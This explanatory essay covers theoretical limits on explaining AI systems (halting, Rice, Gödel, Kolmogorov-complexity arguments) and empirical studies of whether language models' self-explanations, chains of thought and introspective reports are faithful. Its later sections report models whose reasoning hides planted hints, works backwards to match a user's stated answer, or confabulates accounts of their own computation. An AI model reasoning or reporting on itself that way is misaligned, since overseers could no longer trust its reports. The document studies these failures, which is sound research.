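A regulator with a program's full text might want to know whether the program will ever do something forbidden. The classic question of this kind is whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever, which can be hard to answer even for tiny programs. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) gives the example of a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for whole numbers that would refute Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds any. Anyone who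 programs can read it in a few minutes, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to establish that it never stops.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine for every program whether it halts. Suppose a program called Check could. A programmer could then write CheckMate, which runs Check on CheckMate's own text, loops forever if the verdict is "halts", and stops if the verdict is "does not halt". Either verdict would be wrong, so Check cannot exist. The proof works because a program can use a complete description of itself, as Kleene's theorem guarantees.

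Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what a program does. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, then no program can decide correctly for all programs whether they have it. For example, no program can decide for all programs whether they ever refuse an applicant from the northern district. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program's text mentions the district, which a simple search can determine.

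The proof turns any such question into a question about halting. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then refuses every applicant from the northern district. The new program refuses them if P stops, but never reaches that step if P runs forever. A perfect detector of such refusals would therefore determine whether P stops, and Turing showed that no program can do this for every P.

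These results distinguish two meanings of "full disclosure". A lender can publish a text that lets anyone work out how any one applicant would be treated, by running the program and waiting for the result. But that text may not let anyone establish how the program would treat all possible applicants.

### The Comprehensibility Theorem

Turing's theorem concerns a program that never errs. Charlesworth wanted a result that also applies to agents that make mistakes, as people and AI systems do. Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, first published in 2006, concerns an agent A and software S meant to decide whether programs halt. If A can correctly deduce certain facts about when S is right, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems.

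"Correctly deduce" is a demanding condition. For every program P, A must be able to give a formal proof of whether S's verdict on P is wrong and, where such a proof exists, a proof of what the verdict is. A must also prove that S always addresses the question it receives, and draw a few simple conclusions from these results. The condition allows A to be wrong about anything else.

The proof reuses CheckMate. From S, a computer can construct a program S′ that does the opposite of whatever S predicts for it, and runs forever if S gives no verdict. If S gives a verdict, A can prove it wrong and so derive the correct one. If S gives no verdict, A can prove that S′ never halts. In both cases, A solves a problem that S cannot solve, and can prove that it has done so.

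Now let S be a perfect simulation of A. If A could deduce all these facts about S, A could prove that it lacks an ability it has, which is absurd. So no agent can deduce all these facts about software that matches its own ability.

To conclude that "no agent can fully understand itself", Charlesworth needs an assumption in addition to the theorem. The assumption, Knuth's Thesis, is named after the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. In Charlesworth's version, to understand a physical phenomenon fully, one must be able to make deductions about an existing program that accurately simulates it. If no accurate simulation of an agent exists, the thesis alone implies that the agent does not fully understand itself. If one does exist, the same conclusion follows from the thesis and the theorem together.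 Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is true.

This thesis seems stricter than what people normally mean by understanding. Engineers understood steam engines before there were computers to simulate them, yet under this thesis none of them understood a steam engine fully. An AI program at least meets the requirement for a simulation, because a copy of the program can serve as one. But understanding the program "fully" would also require proofs about its verdicts on every possible halting problem. A customer who asks why a bank refused a loan is not asking for anything like that.

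### Gödel and self-knowledge

People who argue that AI systems cannot know themselves often cite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. These theorems concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. The first shows that if a formal system is consistent, has axioms that a computer can list, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then there are arithmetical sentences that it can neither prove nor refute. The second shows that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

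The draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) claims that any coherent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" could understand a theorem about its own limits if somebody else supplied it, but could never come up with it alone. Buono intends this class to include language models and even legal systems.

Formal systems face some limits on what they can prove about themselves. A consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove that there is a sentence it cannot prove, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. But it can prove a theorem about its own limits, namely that if it is consistent, there is such a sentence.

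Buono supports the stronger claim by arguing that each rule acts on small pieces of text and never on the rules themselves, so no series of such steps could produce a conclusion about the rules as a whole. The two-line Python program is a counterexample, because every step it takes is small and mechanical, and its output is its entire set of instructions. Gödel's own proof relies on coding statements about a system as statements within it, a method the draft also uses. The draft also wrongly assumes that a computer can always decide whether a sentence is derivable because it can list all derivations. The list will eventually include every derivable sentence, but a sentence that has not appeared yet might still appear later, however long one waits. In systems expressive enough for Gödel's theorem, no program can decide which sentences are derivable.

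The step from Gödel's theorem to AI is even weaker. The theorem restricts what a consistent system can prove, and proving is much narrower than stating something true. A language model does not have to derive a sentence from axioms before writing it. Even a trivial program that prints every possible string of letters, shortest first, will eventually print a correct statement of its own limits.

Charlesworth reviews earlier attempts to apply Gödel's theorem to minds and agrees with the critics that an intelligent agent may well be inconsistent, in which case the theorem does not apply to it. Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* did much to popularise the comparison, called the idea that people cannot understand their own minds only a "metaphorical analogue" of the theorem. The logician Torkel Franzén praised him for saying so explicitly.

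Informal arguments about self-reference also go wrong easily. Charlesworth's example is the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true." If it were false, some human could correctly prove it, so it would be true. That is a contradiction, so the sentence must be true, which seems to show a limit on human reasoning. But a human has just proved the sentence, which makes it false. The argument shows only that "correctly prove" is too vague to support a conclusion about human reasoning.

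### All questions and one question

The theorems are all about covering every case. Wolpert's rules out a device that can answer every question, Rice's rules out a method that works for every program, and Breuer's rules out a record that captures every detail of the present moment. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant because people usually care about a chosen set of questions, not every possible one.

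Software engineers work within these limits every day. Charlesworth mentions a team coordinated by Microsoft Research in Cambridge that built a tool for proving that real operating-system programs will halt. Turing's theorem implies that no such tool can work for every program, but a company may well be able to use one to find out whether its printer driver will hang. Programmers can also make the proof easier, for instance by putting a fixed limit on how often each step can repeat.

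Strictly speaking, the halting problem and Rice's theorem do not apply to a language model that accepts texts only up to a fixed length, because the number of possible inputs is finite and a computer could in principle try them all. In practice, there are too many to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 4,699 possible inputs. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the general case that the theorems describe.

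The theorems that limit what a system can state about itself do not apply to most questions that an affected person asks. For example, a scoring program that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments can print those points beside the total. No theorem prevents the printout from being correct, but none guarantees that it is, since a programmer could just as easily have the program print one set of points and use another.

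## Why a complete account cannot be short

The complete account that a language model's software can print out is far too long to read. A fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 16 gigabytes, or 128 billion bits. At one character per byte and 2,000 characters per page, the printout would run to 8 million pages. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the printout would take 32 years. Memorising it is even less realistic, since the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or at most 233,000 bits.

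But a long text can have a short equivalent. In Suzuki and Wang's example, one line of code can produce the digits 01 repeated a million times. Perhaps an engineer could condense the 8 million pages to eighty. That would disprove premise 7 of the argument against complete disclosure, which is that a complete account is too long for anyone to follow.

### More rules than texts

Suppose a lender's application form has ten yes-or-no questions. Applicants can fill it in 1,024 ways, and the lender's rule determines whether each is approved or refused. Either outcome is possible for each of the 1,024, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

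Suppose the lender has 800 bits, or 100 characters, to describe its rule. There are only 2⁸⁰⁰ texts of that length, so fewer than one rule in 10⁶⁷ could have its own text. The other rules would have to share, and someone who read a shared text couldn't tell which rule the lender was using. Abbreviations, diagrams and better writers wouldn't help, because the argument depends only on the number of texts. It applies equally to an outside auditor and to a system that describes itself.

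With ten questions this is manageable, because the lender can always list the 1,024 verdicts in a fixed order, which takes 128 characters. But each extra question doubles the list, so twenty questions take about 66 pages and thirty take about 67,000.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) uses this kind of counting in an early, informal argument that some decisions of advanced AI can have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. In one example, a mortgage lender's neural network weighs 100 facts about an applicant. An explanation that names only the top two leaves out the other 98 that contributed, and those two alone might have led to a different decision. An explanation with all 100 facts and every weight is just a copy of the network. Yampolskiy then treats explaining as a kind of lossless compression and points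 out that no method can shorten every possible text, since there are fewer short texts than long ones.

Most rules have no short description, but that doesn't show that any particular network lacks one. Lenders don't pick their rules at random, and "Approve anyone with at least six yeses" fits easily into 100 characters. To find out whether a given system has a short account, we need to know how far its description can be shortened.

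### The shortest program

The standard measure of how short a complete description can be is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million repetitions of 01 have a very low complexity. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because they contain no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. The choice of programming language hardly matters, since a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another. No program can compute the measure in every case. An engineer who finds a short program has shown that the complexity is low, but there is no general way to show that a shorter program doesn't exist.

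*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this measure to AI systems. Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, such as a decision tree that predicts a neural network's outputs. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if the explanation is less complex than the model by more than a small constant, their outputs differ for at least one input.

If an explanation matched the model on every input, the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the model, so the explanation would have to be at least as complex as the model. An explanation that is less complex must therefore differ from the model on at least one input.

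The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one disagreement. Rao uses it to derive a trilemma for regulators, who cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error all at once. They can restrict the complexity of models, tolerate some error in explanations, or accept explanations that people cannot follow.

The word "negligible" is the weak point here. If the output is a yes-or-no verdict, the guaranteed disagreement is a wrong verdict, but possibly about an applicant who will never exist. If the output is a score with six decimal places, the disagreement may be only one millionth. Rao also suspects a contradiction in Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires "sufficient transparency" of accurate high-risk systems, but an explanation with a few harmless errors might well be sufficient.

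### What a good model has to contain

Suzuki and Wang's result covers systems whose outputs depend partly on chance, such as language models. It relates the quality of a model's answers to the length of a complete account of the model.

The measure of quality is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so a better model has lower perplexity. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits.

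The account they have in mind is a "completely faithful" explanation, a text from which a fixed program can compute the probability of every possible answer as precisely as anyone likes. They also need a measure of how complex the environment is, meaning the questions that the AI faces and the right answers to them. For this they use conditional complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer when it is given the question. On average over the questions and answers in the environment:

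log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ conditional complexity − small terms

The small terms are a constant, which is the same for every AI system, and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length.

A line can represent the model's possible answers, with one segment for each answer, as wide as the model's probability for that answer. Pointing to a segment that takes up 1/1,024 of the line requires about ten binary digits. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can draw the same line and use the ten digits to find the answer. The explanation and the digits together describe the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description.

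Four conditions therefore cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. A complex environment makes the right side of the inequality large, and good performance makes the log perplexity small. A completely faithful explanation then has to be long, and people can't interpret a text that is too long to read.

Suppose a model can reliably give the birthdays of a million people, and nobody could work out the dates from the names. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits to record. Anyone with a complete account of the model could use it to recover every date, so the account must contain at least 8.5 million bits, or some 530 pages, however it is worded.

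Suzuki and Wang argue that developers of text and image generators have to give up completely faithful explanations, because they can't simplify the world and shouldn't sacrifice performance or readability. They say developers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. They allow an exception where a simpler, weaker model is good enough.

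The inequality is much weaker for short answers. A program can always produce an answer by quoting it, so the conditional complexity can't exceed the answer's own length by more than a constant. If a system only approves or refuses one credit application at a time, each answer is one bit long, and the inequality doesn't rule out a one-line explanation. For a five-page report, it never requires more than about five pages of explanation. The birthdays require 530 pages only if we count the million names as one question and the million dates as one answer. That is reasonable because a complete account has to cover all of them, but the result therefore matters mainly for systems that hold a great deal of information.

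Complex output isn't enough to rule out a short account either. A program that simulates a million rolls of a die produces a very complex string, but "each face has a probability of one in six" is a complete account of its behaviour. The log perplexity is high because the rolls are unpredictable, and it accounts for all the complexity. Suzuki and Wang prove that there are environments in which the complexity exceeds the lowest possible log perplexity by any chosen amount. Their claim that ordinary conversation is one of these environments is a hypothesis, as they acknowledge, and nobody can calculate whether it is true. Their evidence is that programs did not write good text until large language models arrived. This seems persuasive, since a useful chatbot needs many facts like the birthdays.

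### Short accounts that nobody can follow

Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a substitute for readability, which is hard to define. This is sound for their purpose because, if people can only interpret short texts, proving that no complete account is short also proves that none is interpretable.

A short program can still be hard to understand, as the one that tests Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who warn that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand.

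This matters for some real AI systems. Suppose a program learns chess by playing against itself, starting from parameters set by a fixed random seed. The trained network may have 100 million parameters, but its training code might fill only a few dozen pages, and anyone who reran that code in exactly the same way would get the same parameters. The code is therefore a complete account, and the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low despite its size. Yet an engineer could study the code for years without finding out why the program gave up a bishop on move 20. Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, a limitation Suzuki and Wang mention, and here nearly everything of interest happens during the computation.

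So premise 7 is not quite right, because some opaque systems have short complete accounts. But the argument requires only that people can't follow a complete account, and they can't follow these short ones either.

### Leaving something out

Both theorems concern accounts that are exactly right for every input. Either limit can be relaxed, and the account can then be much shorter.

Suppose the lender with ten questions will accept some errors. Its account could list the verdicts for 614 of the 1,024 possible forms and give a single verdict for the other 410, whichever is more common among them. This account is 40% shorter than the full list and wrong for at most 205 forms, or 20%, however irregular the rule is. The same method works for longer forms, which contradicts Rao's further claim that for a random yes-or-no rule, any appreciably shorter explanation is almost certain to be wrong for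 at least a quarter of the inputs.

Limiting the range of inputs shortens the account even more. If an auditor is interested only in applicants who gave particular answers to five of the questions, just 32 forms remain, and a list of their verdicts takes 32 bits. Rao recommends that regulators specify which inputs an explanation must cover and how much error they will tolerate.

Many useful accounts explain a single decision without reproducing the model, so Rao's theorem doesn't apply to them. If the credit agency in Vienna had told CK that a missed payment lowered her score by 40 points, that statement could have been true even though she couldn't have used it to predict anyone else's score.

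Suzuki and Wang call an explanation incompletely faithful if it doesn't determine the system's whole behaviour, so even a true account is incompletely faithful if it is partial. Their advice on governance should be read with that definition in mind. A company can cite their theorem to justify leaving things out, but not to justify giving CK a reason that played no part in her refusal.

The birthdays example also shows that leaving out detail can improve an account. Most readers would learn more from the sentence "The model has memorised a list of names and dates" than from all 530 pages it leaves out.

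### Models small enough to read

Rudin agrees with Rao that a simpler explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, but concludes that developers should instead build models that people can read.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced just three rules from data on Broward County, Florida:

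- predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it has similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS on the Broward County data. Its few lines are a complete account of how it works. A defendant can apply them by hand, and can object that they treat a 19-year-old man and a 19-year-old woman differently. They also leave less room for clerical mistakes than COMPAS does. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error.

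COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, not because it is too complex or because a theorem rules out a short account of it. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret the model if its owner published it.

Rudin argues that accuracy does not generally require a black box when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers improved accuracy more by interpreting their results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Their most accurate models were simple ones.

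More recent evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) built a predictor that scores each case with a readable linear rule, a list of weights to multiply by that case's entries in the table. Across 386 evaluations, it trailed TabICLv2, a strong opaque model for tables, by 1.1 percentage points. Some lenders might accept that gap in exchange for readability, while others would be more concerned about the bad loans it could cause.

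But this readable predictor relies on TabICLv2, an opaque model. It first fits one linear rule to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it uses TabICLv2's internal representations to find similar past cases, then fits a correction to the linear rule's errors on those cases. The resulting account is faithful about the last step but incomplete. An applicant can see exactly how much each entry added to her final linear score, but not why the predictor compared her with those particular people or why her neighbour's income carried a different weight.

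Rudin's case is strongest for decisions about credit, bail and similar matters, where most of the relevant facts fit in a table and the output is a verdict or a score. For one such task, the Broward County rules are a counterexample to Yampolskiy's view that limiting an AI system to explainable decisions would make its decisions worse, which could be dangerous. Rao and Suzuki and Wang have the better case for writing, translation and open-ended conversation. Nobody has written a chatbot with only a few rules, and a model that can answer questions about almost anything has to contain a great deal. Images fall in between. Rudin concedes that deep learning brings large gains there and that interpretability is harder to define, but thinks developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

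A bank could also use a language model to approve or refuse loans from a ten-question form. The complete account would then be millions of pages long, but only because the bank chose a language model for a task that may not need one. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It seems easier to enforce, since a regulator can check a reported accuracy figure but would struggle to prove that no interpretable model performs equally well.

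Under either rule, the bank might end up using a points table to make its decisions and the language model only to write the letters. Anyone could then check the letters against the table. Someone who asks a chatbot why it recommended one medicine over another has no such table and usually gets only the chatbot's own explanation.

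## Judging a language model's explanation of itself

A chatbot that recommends one blood-pressure tablet over another will usually list its reasons if the patient asks. A doctor could check whether the reasons are medically sound, but it is harder to find out whether they influenced the recommendation, because the chatbot generates the list the same way it generated the recommendation, by predicting the next token.

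### A second run of the model

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes what happens when somebody asks a model to explain an output, O. The software runs the model again on the conversation, including O and the request, and the model writes a new text, E. This procedure does not look up the parameters or activations that produced O. If the user asks for an answer and an explanation together, as in "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer", the request may improve O, but E still has no special connection to the mechanism that produced it. Sarkar concludes that texts like E do not explain the mechanism, and calls them "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they appear to explain.

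Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes, for example, how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that stand for something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". They traced which features influenced which others and found two parallel calculations. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the model's answer.

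When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1. This method works, but it doesn't match what the researchers had found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide and developed its own method.

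The tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model might also carry the 1 in a part the tracing missed. But the last-digit calculation certainly affects what the model writes. The same 6-and-9 feature was active when the model was completing the publication year 1995 in a list of references. When the researchers replaced it with a 9-and-9 feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

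Sarkar also argues that E cannot reflect the mechanism if information about the mechanism is not available to the model when it writes E. That condition is doubtful, because a language model writing a token can draw on the activations it computed for earlier tokens as well as on the words themselves. Some trace of how it got 95 may therefore still be available when it writes E. Sarkar is right that nothing guarantees the model will use that trace, and only experiments can show whether it does.

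People readily believe a language model's explanations of itself. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was real and could be found in legal databases.

Self-explanations are still useful if nobody mistakes them for a record of the computation. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model mostly needs to know what the formula does, and can check the model's explanation against the formula. Likewise, the patient can ask a doctor whether the chatbot's reasons are good. The explanation has to be faithful to the computation only if the patient wants to know why the chatbot recommended that tablet, for instance because the manufacturer might have paid for a line in the chatbot's instructions.

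### Planted hints

Nobody can look up the true reason for most of a model's answers, but an experimenter can add a known influence to the prompt. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then answers C when the same question comes with a note that a professor favours C. The note changed the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention the note.

Most experiments on how language models explain themselves examine the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written after the answer, because each new token depends on the text so far, which means the reasoning can help produce the answer. Many researchers assume that it is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,000 papers on the technique and estimated that 21.7% of them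 depend on the reasoning text being a true account of the model's reasoning, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

In an early experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the multiple-choice options in the example questions in their prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' reasoning contained detailed arguments for whichever answer they gave, but never any mention of the pattern.

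Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the unfaithful chains of thought in that study tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not evidence of candour. Young also reports, from the same study, that when further training made models exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

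Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 41,832 runs, a hint changed the answer 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so these figures are approximate. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a reader who sees only the answer would usually miss them.

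AI agents, which carry out tasks using other programs as tools, may come across hints about a user's views while reading emails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning. When an answer followed the user's leaning, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned deciding to tailor the answer.

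All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the evidence came through a tool rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the user's leaning. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Overall, only about half of the answers followed the user's leaning, so some may have matched it by coincidence, with no decision to record. That could make the models look less faithful than they are, but it doesn't readily explain why identical text had different effects in a message and in a tool's output.

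A chain of thought that omits a cause may still be partly true. Barez and colleagues caution that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness, and they distinguish several ways reasoning goes wrong. In one, the model writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, two lines later without comment. The answer is right, but any careful reader can see that the written steps can't have produced it.

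Other failures leave no such sign. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that a user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't compute the cosine. Its reasoning gave the value as 0.8, and the trace of its features showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When another problem required the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that the model did compute the square root of 64. Both written chains of thought look like ordinary working.

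Real causes are also more varied than planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that looks for odd behaviour in response to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, when explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma-3-27B claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The names of the two inputs had misled the model, which made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts but in only one of 30 after the program renamed the inputs a and b.

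Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict the effect of such edits. This standard is stricter than checking whether the explanation mentions a hint. A model that attributed every answer to the user's note would pass a simple hint test, but anyone who deleted the note and got the same answer would see that the explanation was wrong.

### Reports that follow the wording

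Some self-explanations describe the model's state instead of its reasons. An agent may report that it is stuck or making good progress, and its supervisor may use that report to decide whether to step in. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports depend on how the task is going or on the words in the prompt.

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a validator that rejected every attempt with a new error. Each time a model used a tool, it had to label its current state and rate how unpleasant that state was from 1 to 7. One tool was described as clearing away "processing strain", but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control runs, a tool with a neutral description returned a message that the system was working normally.

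After the models used the reset tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded at the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings fell by 1.52 and GPT-5.1's by only 0.38, probably because GPT-5.1's were already low. Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic" in one run, but its ratings did not change on average after it used the neutral tool. The soothing description was enough to lower ratings even when the tool returned a bland message. In further runs, Szeider told the models that such wording was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress, but ratings still fell for two of the four.

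These reports may be accurate. The description could have changed something inside the model, much as a placebo can change how a patient feels, and the ratings could have accurately reflected that change. Szeider accepts this possibility, and the experiment can't rule it out. It matters to anyone interested in the model's internal state, but a supervisor who wants to know whether the data has gone through should ignore the ratings either way and check the validator.

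### Planted states

A report can be accurate without being caused by what it describes. Suppose a car's fuel gauge tracked the distance driven since the last fill-up instead of the level in the tank. It would usually be right, but not if the tank leaked. Similarly, a bank's language model may generate a correct explanation that it gave income the most weight, but only because that is a good guess about lenders in general.

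In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report of its own state as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must be internal, which excludes a model that only draws conclusions from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must in some way represent the fact that it is in the state, and not just translate an impulse into words.

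Testing for grounding means changing the model's state and seeing whether its report changes too. Lindsey did this with a method called concept injection. To obtain the concept "all capitals", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. The difference, a list of numbers, represents the concept. Lindsey then added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything about loudness, so it could not have inferred this from its own text.

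Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best strength and the best stage of the computation. Older Claude models did worse. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, as Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, so false alarms do not explain the result. But Lindsey warns that other details in the replies, such as a remark that the thought stood out "unnaturally", may be confabulations, which are fluent but false statements.

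In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a conversation as if Claude Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model replied that it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations just before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intentions depended on its earlier activations as well as the text, contrary to what Sarkar's argument would suggest. The account was also wrong, because Lindsey had planted both the word and the apparent intention.

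In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that a model could pass the injection test by detecting that something is unusual, without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even though the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models in Lindsey's study, because researchers outside Anthropic have no access to their activations.

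Ferrara obtained an even more negative result with eight open-weight models of up to 15 billion parameters. In more than 78,000 measurements, Ferrara either altered part of a model's computation or left it alone, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The answers separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations did contain the information, since a simple classifier that read them could tell altered from unaltered runs 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in another.

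These models are probably much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, so the studies don't contradict each other. Lindsey's result shows that grounded self-reports are possible, but the model failed to report four out of five injections even under ideal conditions, so its self-reports are unreliable evidence of how it works.

### What an outside observer could guess

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the view that a model can, under suitable prompting or training, draw on internal information about itself that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. If a second model could instead describe the first just as well by reading the same conversation, there would be little point in asking the first about itself.

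*Looking Inward* (2024) tests how well models know their own behaviour by asking them to predict their answers to hypothetical questions. Without special training, most models' predictions matched their own behaviour about as well as they matched other models' behaviour. Only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only narrowly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports, however, that after training, a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour did.

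Other comparisons found no advantage. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) concerns temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature had been high or low. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they did this no better than they judged other models' temperatures. This is a hard test, because the software normally applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model may have no internal information about it. A result in *Agentic Large Language Models* is stronger evidence against an advantage, because it concerns those probabilities. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

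Some apparent successes disappear when researchers account for what a model can infer from the input. In a study that Singh and colleagues re-examined, experimenters sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Llama-3.1-8B did well, but it could have done so without knowledge of its own activations, because the groups largely followed whether a sentence described something wrong, such as telling a baby "I hated her" instead of "I loved her", and the model could tell that from the words. When Singh and colleagues used groups that no longer matched the sentences' meaning, its accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the larger group.

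Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because a model must also represent its own states as states. An alarm that goes off when the activations get too large would detect many injections, but nobody would say it monitors itself. This requirement is reasonable for a theory of introspection, but a court or an auditor needs less. They can rely on a model's report as long as it depends on the state it describes, just as drivers can rely on a fuel gauge that doesn't represent itself as a gauge, as long as the needle depends on the fuel.

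### Whether training helps

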